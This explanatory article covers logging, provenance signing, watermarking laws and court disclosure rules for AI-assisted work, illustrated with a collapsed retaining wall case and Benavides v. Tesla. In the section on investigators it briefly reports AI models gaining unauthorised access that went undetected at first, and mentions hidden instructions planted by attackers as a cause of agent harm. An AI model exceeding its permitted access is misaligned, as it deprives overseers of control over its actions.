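These lines are better than a bare AI-use flag because they name the tool and are attached to the exact change. But they apply to a whole commit, so the message looks the same whether AI wrote three lines of code out of 500 or all of them. Developers could separate the AI's work from their own corrections by saving each in its own commit. However, many teams combine small commits before adding them to the main project, to keep its history readable, and that would merge the AI's lines with the developer's again.

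### Europe's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

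For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. But logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The last item resembles the approval field in the agent's log and gives an investigator a particular person to question.

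These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The transparency rules for deepfakes and published text therefore apply well before the rules on logs. An AI system that only helps an engineer write a report for one side in a lawsuit would probably not fall into either high-risk category.

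Six months is also short for many disputes. A wall might collapse two years after the engineer approved its design, and the homeowners might need another year to bring a claim. California avoids this problem by requiring the draft to be kept as long as the report. The EU's minimum is better suited to finding faults in a system that is still in use.

### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes of harm by an AI agent into three groups: the system, such as its training data; the context, such as an attacker's hidden instructions; and the agent's handling of the task, such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that to tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

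The log suggests that the agent misjudged the task when it deleted the borehole file. To find out whether it does this regularly, an investigator would have to rerun the same model version on similar folders. They would also want to know whether the deletion tool could have compared the files' contents, because a better tool might have prevented the mistake. They can use the log to decide what to test, but may need the provider to give them the means to test it.

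Reviewing every entry in such detailed records would take a lot of staff time. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in a run and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, one run takes an hour and 40 minutes to review. A firm with 50 runs a day would need about ten full-time reviewers. The firm could instead have software pick out deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and check a random sample of the rest. It would still miss some incidents, as Anthropic missed one in its first search for unauthorised access by its models.

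Privacy is a harder problem, because a record kept for one purpose can be used for another. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The general duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their data.

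Police drafts have the same problem, since they can contain the words of victims, children and passers-by. Access controls help, and Axon's system now records when someone downloads or deletes an original draft. Organisations can also keep the sensitive parts of a log for less time than the rest. The engineer's firm could delete its copies of prompts and file contents once a project's review period ends, and keep the short list of tool calls, approvals and results for as long as a client can sue.

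## What does a signed chain of custody prove?

If the engineer's firm keeps the log of the deleted borehole file on its own server, the builder's lawyers can reasonably ask whether anyone has edited the log. The firm can answer with two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A newspaper can use the same tools to show where a photograph came from and what its staff did to it.

### Hashes and signatures

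A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single pixel in a photograph would alter its hash just as thoroughly. No one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, and guessing would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts.

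A hash shows whether a file has changed, but not who vouched for it. Someone who wants to sign files has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. Their software combines the private key with the file's hash to make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it:

signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

Check(public key, H(file), signature) = valid or invalid

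People also need to know whose public key it is. A certificate links the key to a name, such as a camera maker's, and is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it. If someone misuses the private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, which means announcing that nobody should trust it any more.

### One photograph, four manifests

The best-known system built on these tools is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, lets software that creates or changes a file attach a manifest, a signed set of statements about what happened to the file.

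Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the collapsed retaining wall. An editor uses an AI tool to remove a distracting pipe, exports a smaller copy and publishes it. The table gives simplified manifests, loosely modelled on the examples in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026). The hashes are invented.

| Step | Actions listed | Source file | Signer | Hash of the picture |
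|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Created by a camera | None | Camera maker | 7f3a… |
| AI edit | Opened; edited with AI in a rectangle of 415 × 390 pixels | The capture | Software company | c81e… |
| Export | Opened; resized | The AI edit | Software company | 09bd… |
| Publication | Opened; published | The exported copy | Newspaper | 09bd… |

The last two hashes match because the newspaper added its signature without changing the picture. Each manifest after the first also contains a hash of the manifest before it. If someone deleted the AI edit from the second manifest, its hash would no longer match the hash stored in the third. But they could remove the whole record and sign a new one that presents the edited picture as an original. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this among the standard's known weaknesses. A careful reader might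 still notice that the new signature isn't the camera maker's.

Besides an AI-use flag, the manifest for the AI edit can include the AI model's name, the editor's prompt and the level of human oversight. Most of these additional details are optional, and software that doesn't work in clearly defined regions may leave out the rectangle.

The rectangle could matter a great deal, because poor drainage is a common reason retaining walls fail and the engineer might need to see a pipe that the editor took for clutter. From the manifest, the engineer would learn which part of the picture to distrust and that there is an original to ask for.

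Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that a manifest's signature comes from the vendor of the hardware or software. The second manifest's entry in the signer column therefore identifies the company whose program removed the pipe, but not the editor who used it. To record who made the edit, someone has to add a separate identity assertion, in which a person or organisation proves control of a digital identity and states their role.

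### Logs that show tampering

The engineer's firm could link the entries in its action log in the same way. The hash of each entry would cover both the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone at the firm changes the approval screen in the log from "Delete 1 duplicate?" to "Delete BH3_lab.csv?", so that the engineer seems to have approved deleting that exact file. This changes the hash of that entry and every hash after it. But the firm controls the log and could recalculate all the hashes in under a second. To prevent this, the firm has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the client or a time-stamping service. If it does so every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of the log.

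Hashes can also reduce the privacy problem with detailed logs. The firm could log the hash of a prompt and delete the prompt after the review period. If the engineer later produced a copy, the firm could use the hash to check whether the text was the same. The software should add random characters to each prompt before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a short prompt by hashing guesses.

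None of this helps with an action that the software never logged, or with an entry that was false when it was written.

### What a valid record leaves open

One of C2PA's guiding principles is that its specification should contain no "value judgments" about whether the information in a record is good or bad. Software should only check that the statements in the record belong to the file, have the correct form and show no sign of tampering.

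| Question about the photograph | Does a valid manifest answer it? |
|---|---|
| Whose certificate signed the record? | Yes |
| What did the signer declare? | Yes |
| Has the protected part of the file changed since? | Yes |
| Was the declaration true? | No |
| Did the scene really happen? | No |
| Is another picture false because it has no record? | No |

A camera signs a photograph of an accident whether the accident is real or staged. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a valid signed history can omit the disputed event. For example, if the editor had removed the pipe in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the later manifests might not include the edit. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that someone may modify a file without updating its record.

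People can learn even less from a missing record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of a file's history "when present and silent when absent". Someone may have lost the record by taking a screenshot, or the camera may never have made one.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Even the first "yes" in the table depends on the signer protecting its keys and the devices that use them. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a signing service for its Z6III camera, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a problem eight days later and then suspended the service. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could put a genuine Nikon signature on an image it hadn't taken. Digital Camera World's *Nikon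 revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. Revoking them all was probably the only safe choice, but it also affected photographers who had signed only their own work.

Revoking a certificate works only if the software that checks signatures also checks for revocation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested this with an AI image that Horshack had signed using the camera. After Nikon revoked the certificate, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA specification makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because looking up a certificate online can reveal what someone is examining. Golaszewski and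 colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids them.

They also found that someone could replace a record's time stamp without detection, and that the signature doesn't protect some parts of a file. Records can expire too. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed. According to the specification, a photograph's manifest should stay valid indefinitely. A year is too short for many disputes, as is the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

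Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. The cryptography itself is sound, and most of their remedies are ordinary engineering, such as mandatory revocation checks and independent security audits. The January 2026 version of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

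### How many posts get a label?

A sound record helps viewers only if it reaches them. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Compression is a problem even when the manifest survives, because it changes the file's hash even though the picture looks the same. A platform that compresses uploads therefore has to sign a manifest for the new version, as the software did for the export.

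Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how well platforms pass this information on. In October 2025 it reported on 516 posts of AI-made images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos that its reporter made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, which uses Meta's "AI info" label, labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

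Both AI companies and platforms were at fault. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai service, so there was no C2PA record for a platform to read. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. These were also fairly easy cases, because the images came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. People who want to deceive can choose tools that add no mark, so the rates for deceptive content are probably lower.

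### Watermarks and metadata

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, for example in tiny changes to the brightness of pixels. A screenshot loses the manifest, which is stored as metadata alongside the picture, but it can preserve a watermark. A watermark usually holds much less information than a manifest, so C2PA's solution is to store a copy of the manifest in a database and put a reference to it in the watermark. Someone who finds a screenshot of the wall can then use the watermark to find the record of the AI edit.

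The manifest makes up for some of the watermark's weaknesses. It names a signer and can include a thumbnail of the picture, so a person can notice if the watermark has led them to the wrong record.

Jia and colleagues measure durability as the chance that a mark remains readable after a file has travelled its usual route. Suppose the metadata survives 30% of uploads and the watermark survives 80%. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is

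1 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 86%

But if every upload that destroys the watermark also destroys the metadata, the figure would be only 80%. Jia and colleagues warn that two seemingly independent signals can fail together, for example when someone runs a picture through another AI model.

The two marks can also contradict each other. A picture might have a watermark from an AI image generator and also a valid signed record that lists only human edits. Either could be misleading, so software that checks pictures should show both results instead of combining them into one score.

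### The EU's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Providers that follow the EU's voluntary code generally have to use both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single technique is currently good enough. Freshfields explains that the metadata needs a secure time stamp, while fingerprinting (recognising a file from its content) and internal logging are now optional. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and none if it is 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) or shorter. The AI system's thirty-page draft on the retaining wall would therefore have a watermark,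 though the engineer's rewriting would probably weaken it. The European Commission's July guidelines require a mark on AI summaries but not on translations or grammar corrections.

The code also requires providers to offer a detection tool, normally for free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make unusually heavy use of an expensive tool, but never regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or independent researchers. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a newsroom doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn. That would be a big improvement on the situation in August 2026, when Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 AI companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

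### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law also took effect on 2 August 2026, but the state rewrote parts of it within two months. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the original version, which covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The law has never applied to text, but it originally required providers to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users an optional visible label, and supply a free detection tool.

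SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September, removed the user threshold and the optional visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The hidden disclosure must now state whether AI created or altered the content and give the provider, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. The bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), exempts minor changes such as cropping and colour adjustment. The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Metadata alone is unlikely to meet that standard because a screenshot removes it, so many providers will probably need watermarks in California too.

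A second new law, whose text CalMatters (2026) also publishes, addresses the gap that Indicator measured. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect these records, show users whether AI or a camera made the content, and not knowingly strip the records where feasible. The law covers only records that follow widely adopted standards.

| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
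| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of new systems | Mark AI output |
| 30 September 2026 | California: providers of any size | Hidden disclosure and free verification tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: providers of older systems | Mark AI output |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms | Detect, show and preserve records |
| 1 January 2027 | California: sites that offer AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that lack the disclosure |
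| 2 February 2027 | EU: providers that signed the code | Make watermark detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras and recorders | Let users include disclosures, by default |

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that broke one rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford.

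### Is it better to sign human work?

The camera rule takes a different approach by having genuine pictures signed as well as AI ones marked. Marking AI work depends on every developer taking part, including those whose customers want to deceive people, while signing real photographs needs only the people who want to be believed. News organisations have good reason to sign theirs, and in May 2026 Canon began offering them a system that issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and checks a picture's history (Canon, 2026).

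This makes it easier for signing to spread one user at a time, because a newspaper benefits from its first signed photograph even if no other newspaper signs. But signing does little to expose unsigned fakes until nearly everyone takes part. Suppose people see 1,000 pictures, 700 from cameras and 300 made by AI, and 120 of the AI-made ones still have a record when they reach viewers. The table shows what a missing record would mean, depending on how many of the camera pictures have one.

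| Camera pictures with a record | All pictures without a record | Share of those that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 845 | 21% |
| 60% | 460 | 39% |
| 95% | 215 | 84% |

In the first row, a picture without a record is slightly less likely to be AI-made than the 30% average for all the pictures. In the last row, a missing record is a strong warning sign, but it would also cast suspicion on 35 genuine pictures.

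The strategy also works much better for photographs than for text. A camera at least records light from something in front of it, but keystrokes don't show whether the typist composed a sentence or copied it from a chatbot.

Some of those 35 pictures might come from people with good reasons not to sign. Suppose one of the builder's employees photographs a blocked drain behind the wall and sends the picture anonymously to the newspaper. Nikon's signed records can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer, according to its manual. Even without a name, the builder might be able to work out from the time who was on site. California's verification tools are not allowed to reveal personal information without the person's consent, and the person must first be warned that the information becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint". But once cameras add records by default,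 an employee who has never heard of the setting may send a record without realising it.

C2PA encourages software makers to let people control what a record includes, and its format lets someone remove a statement if the manifest declares the removal. Some products instead leave sensitive details outside the signature's protection. Golaszewski and colleagues found that one phone did this with location, so someone could insert a false location without invalidating the signature. They suggest using additional signatures to handle removals safely.

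The newspaper could also keep the employee's signed original in confidence, check it, and publish a copy under its own signature. Readers would then have to take the newspaper's word for the first link in the chain, as they already do with an anonymous quotation.

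## What do courts need to test evidence and assign responsibility?

A court can order people to produce records and answer questions under oath, so it doesn't have to take a newspaper's word for where a photograph came from. But lawyers have to know there is something to ask about. Many courts therefore require some information about AI at the outset, in the documents people file.

### Three rules for court filings

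The Civil Justice Council looked at rules from several countries for its consultation paper. The shortest example comes from the Northern District of Texas, where a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page under a set heading. This is an AI-use flag, but the judge can also order the party to identify which parts AI prepared.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in one of his cases to disclose it, identify exactly which portions contain AI-generated content, name the tool, and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the case record.

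Under the New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note, a witness statement must say that AI did not generate its content. A lawyer who uses AI for written submissions must confirm in the submissions that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The table compares the three rules for a lawyer's written argument.

| What the lawyer must state | Northern District of Texas | Judge Arteaga | New South Wales |
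|---|---|---|---|
| That AI was used | Yes | Yes | Only by implication |
| Which parts | If the judge asks | Yes | No |
| Which tool, and how | No | Yes | No |
| What the lawyer checked | No | Citations are accurate | Authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant |

Suppose the homeowners' lawyer cites a real case that has nothing to do with retaining walls. The Texas flag would not reveal the problem. Judge Arteaga's certificate might still be true if the case name and page number are right. Ontario's certificate of authenticity doesn't cover relevance either, and only New South Wales requires the lawyer to vouch for it.

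Judge Arteaga's demand that lawyers identify the exact portions written with AI is the hardest to meet. A lawyer who has rewritten an AI draft three times would need an edit log to answer accurately, and the judge would still have to check the citations in the passages the lawyer wrote alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 filings, eight of the 32 faulty ones came from lawyers who had used no AI. A rule requiring only AI users to certify their checks would miss those eight.

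Singapore's courts require less at the start. They allow AI and don't require lawyers to declare its use, but a court user may have to declare that they followed the guidance on accuracy. This saves time when nothing looks wrong, although the judge has to notice a reason to ask.

### Why England would treat witnesses differently

The Civil Justice Council published its consultation on 17 February 2026 and its final report on 29 October. The council makes 15 recommendations in the report. Some are for the committee that writes the civil procedure rules to change them, while others are for legal regulators to work on joint guidance, or for the council itself to consider guidance for people without a lawyer.

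For advocates, the council kept its original position that a responsible lawyer's name is enough. Local Government Lawyer reports that the council also rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools. Parties would not need the court's permission to use AI, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

Most respondents to the consultation agreed about advocates. Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI* (2026) warned that a general declaration could lead to side disputes over how much technological help a lawyer has to disclose. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, saw no principled reason to disclose AI-assisted research when nobody has to disclose using Westlaw, a legal database that increasingly includes AI. It thought the New South Wales wording might be suitable if there had to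 be a declaration, because that wording only restates lawyers' existing duties.

A court can penalise a lawyer who breaks that duty with anything from a public reprimand to a referral to the police. It has no comparable professional authority over an ordinary witness, from whom it wants an account of what they remember in their own words. The final recommendations would require a witness of fact to declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement.

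AI can damage a witness statement without inventing anything. The Birmingham Law Society points out that it may subtly change the emphasis, the order of events or how confident the witness sounds. For example, a neighbour might say, "I think I heard water behind the wall, maybe around Christmas." An AI system asked to tidy this up could produce, "In late December I heard water running behind the wall." The neighbour might well sign this version, and the builder's lawyers may never learn that the neighbour was unsure.

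The consultation had proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not altered, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the evidence. The final version is less specific about editing. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the working group stressed that its concern was the result of using AI rather than the use itself or the tool. A witness could therefore dictate to transcription software, provided it recorded their words faithfully.

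"Influenced" is difficult to apply, though. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count. If the neighbour asked a chatbot what the small drainage holes in a retaining wall are for, and then remembered they had been blocked, it is hard to say whether AI influenced the evidence.

The declaration is also hard to test. In its consultation paper, the Civil Justice Council recognised that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless someone had to keep the notes or audio of the witness's interview. A recording would quickly show whether the neighbour said "I think".

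### A witness's saved AI documents

Such records can affect whether a trial continues. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) describes a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court in which the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare. The witness's phone contained a summary of what they remembered, followed by practice cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The judge decided that this amounted to coaching and stopped the case.

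The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a trial. Coaching is usually dangerous because it happens in private, but here the jury could see all of the AI material. The witness had also recorded an interview shortly after first complaining to the police, long before using AI. The jury only needed to compare the witness's answers in cross-examination with those the AI had suggested.

The judges still thought witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI. They warned that a complainant who uses AI this way may face a more intrusive search of their online activity. A witness who had deleted the documents might have avoided that search, but the jury would have had less evidence to consider if the use of AI had been discovered later.

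### What an expert would have to explain

The council recommended that experts declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. It didn't recommend that they declare when a report contains no AI-generated material, because experts can properly rely on such material. According to So, a judge has since told expert witnesses to be open about AI use, in line with the council's recommendation.

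AI use among experts was already fairly common when the council began its work. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, 20% said they had used AI in that role. The council was also concerned that experts who don't disclose AI use could gain an unfair advantage over those who do.

The Bar Council had doubts about adding a declaration to the expert's statement of truth. Some reports already contain the sentence "AI has been used in the preparation of this document", and experts might think that was enough. Worse, they might treat disclosing AI use as a substitute for checking the AI's output. The danger is greatest when both sides share a single expert, because there is no opposing expert to catch mistakes.

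The final report calls for enough detail to test the evidence, so the one-sentence declaration should not be enough. The detail needed will vary from report to report. For the retaining wall, the engineer might write entries like those below.

| Detail | What the engineer could write | How the builder's lawyers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The product, model version and date | Look up known weaknesses and rerun the task |
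| Task | "It extracted 46 soil values from 14 borehole logs" | Compare the values with the logs |
| Correction | "It used a value from the wrong borehole, which I replaced" | Repeat the calculation with both values |
| Checking | "I compared all 46 values with the laboratory sheets" | Pick several values and ask the engineer about them |

The correction is easy to test because it changes a number. In a simplified check on whether a wall will slide, engineers calculate a factor of safety:

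factor of safety = *W* × tan(*φ*) / *P*

*W* is the weight pressing the wall onto the ground, *P* is the sideways push of the soil behind it, and *φ* is the friction angle at the wall's base, which is larger when the base grips better. The wall should hold if the factor is above 1. Suppose *W* is 150 kilonewtons per metre of wall and *P* is 80. The 34° angle from the wrong borehole gives a factor of 1.26, so the wall appears safe. The correct angle of 26° gives 0.91, which means the wall slides.

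The builder's own engineer could repeat this in a few minutes without judging whether AI is trustworthy. An AI-use flag would not have shown either angle.

### Does naming the tool shift the blame?

In the consultation, the Civil Justice Council proposed that experts should name their AI tools. But it was unsure about requiring this in every declaration, because it worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility to the tool.

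The best reply came from the Bar Council, which argued that if a declaration is meant to show whether AI has made a document less reliable, readers can judge that accurately only if they know which tool was used. The Bar Council would make an exception for skeleton arguments (written summaries of a lawyer's case) where a lawyer has certified that the AI's output was checked.

That exception is sensible, because a citation is right or wrong whichever product suggested it. An expert's calculation is different. Engineers have long named the laboratory that tested their soil samples and the software that ran their calculations, and nobody thinks the laboratory is giving the opinion. A statement like "I used this system, and I am responsible for the result" should address most of the worry about blame.

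Naming the tool is also useful for machine translation. The council suggested allowing public translation tools if the party says which one it used, since the other side has the original and can run it through the same tool. The Birmingham Law Society would ask for the tool's name in expert reports and possibly some translations, but not in lawyers' arguments.

A product name alone may not be enough to repeat the work. The company may have replaced the model behind it by the time of the trial, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. The expert should also record the version and keep the prompts and original output.

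### Evidence without an expert

American judges face a further problem when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert to explain it. Suppose the builder's lawyers submit an AI analysis concluding that the homeowners' garden sprinklers caused the collapse. The employee who ran the system can describe what they typed but can't explain how the system reached its conclusion, so the homeowners' lawyer has nobody to cross-examine about the reasoning.

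Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for human experts to machine-generated evidence of this kind. Under the existing Rule 702, the party offering expert evidence must show that it more likely than not helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rule 707 would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

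The conditions require different records. The action log would show which facts the system received. Published tests, perhaps with help from a system card, might show that its method is generally reliable. To show that the system applied the method reliably to this wall, the builder would need the log again, and probably a test on walls whose cause of failure is already known. A party with only a system card would therefore lack evidence of which facts the system received and whether it applied the method reliably.

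The federal advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. Some critics think Rule 702 is already enough. Others fear that a separate rule for machine evidence would encourage parties to offer it without an expert, the one person the other side could question. The second objection seems stronger, because a rule meant to control this evidence could make it look more credible.

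The comment period on proposed Rule 707 closed on 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before 1 December 2027, because the Supreme Court would first have to adopt it and send it to Congress.

### Suing the company that made the system

So far the wall has been evidence in a dispute about someone else's mistake. When the AI system itself may have caused the harm, the injured person has to decide whom to sue, and the company with the best records may be the defendant.

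The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Those users are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. The committee thinks responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

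The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct way to claim compensation from the developer. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, so a log with the model version and date could help a court decide which law applies.

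Suppose an engineer in Ireland designs a wall in 2027 using an AI system that went on sale that year. The system takes the friction angle from the wrong borehole, the engineer misses the mistake, and the wall falls and breaks a homeowner's leg. To win against the provider, the homeowner must prove that the system was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The engineer's failure to notice the mistake wouldn't reduce what the provider owes the homeowner, though the provider might recover some of the money from the engineer.

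The homeowner probably has a medical report and a photograph of the rubble, while the provider has the test results and perhaps the logs. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, instead of handing over only long raw logs. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

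Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| What the claimant can establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
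| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, most obviously with good records. For example, a provider would have a strong defence if its log showed that the system read the right file and that the engineer later typed in the wrong figure.

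The duty in the first row covers only evidence the defendant has at its disposal, so a provider that never kept a log may have nothing to disclose. This gives companies some reason to record less. The last row partly offsets this, because missing logs can make a case excessively difficult to prove, but the homeowner would still have to show that a defect was likely.

General test results might not be enough to show that a system's error caused a particular harm. In the earlier example, System A misread 31% of the values in scanned borehole logs. If the engineer used it for 40 such values, it almost certainly got some wrong. But the chance that it misread the one value that mattered is only 31%, well short of more likely than not. The homeowner could argue that a system with that error rate is defective, but would need the system's log, or the original borehole sheet and the finished design,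 to connect the defect to this wall.

The claim could also fail if the logs have been deleted by the time it is brought. The directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Both periods are far longer than the EU's six-month minimum for keeping high-risk systems' logs.

### An explanation someone can use

A person affected by an automated decision can learn nothing from the log of it, even if the log is complete. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused an applicant a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check indicated that they might not be able to pay. The applicant asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached that result.

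EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The court held that this means the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may be enough.

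For example, suppose a credit score starts at 560, adds two points for each month at the applicant's current address, and subtracts 80 for each missed payment. The pass mark is 600. Someone with 30 months at their address and one missed payment gets

560 + (2 × 30) − (80 × 1) = 540

A useful explanation would be that the person fell 60 points short, and would have passed with a score of 620 if not for the missed payment. If the payment wasn't theirs, they would know what to dispute. An AI-use flag would show only that a machine was involved, which they probably already suspected.

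Companies often object that such explanations reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law can't automatically exclude the right to an explanation because a trade secret is at stake.

The company can explain a past decision accurately only if it still has the data and the version of the system it used at the time. If the points for a missed payment changed last month, an explanation based on today's system would be wrong. The right also covers only certain automated decisions about people, so it wouldn't help the homeowner with the broken leg.

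### The data in a crashed Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much can depend on a single record. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

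The car had saved data about the crash and sent a copy to Tesla within minutes. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the data. A specialist working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The company denied deliberately hiding anything. The claimants used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead while Autopilot stayed on.

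The car's records also helped Tesla, which argued that the driver had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the system's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. An appeal could change the amount or the finding of liability, but the data would still have been important to how the jury saw the crash.

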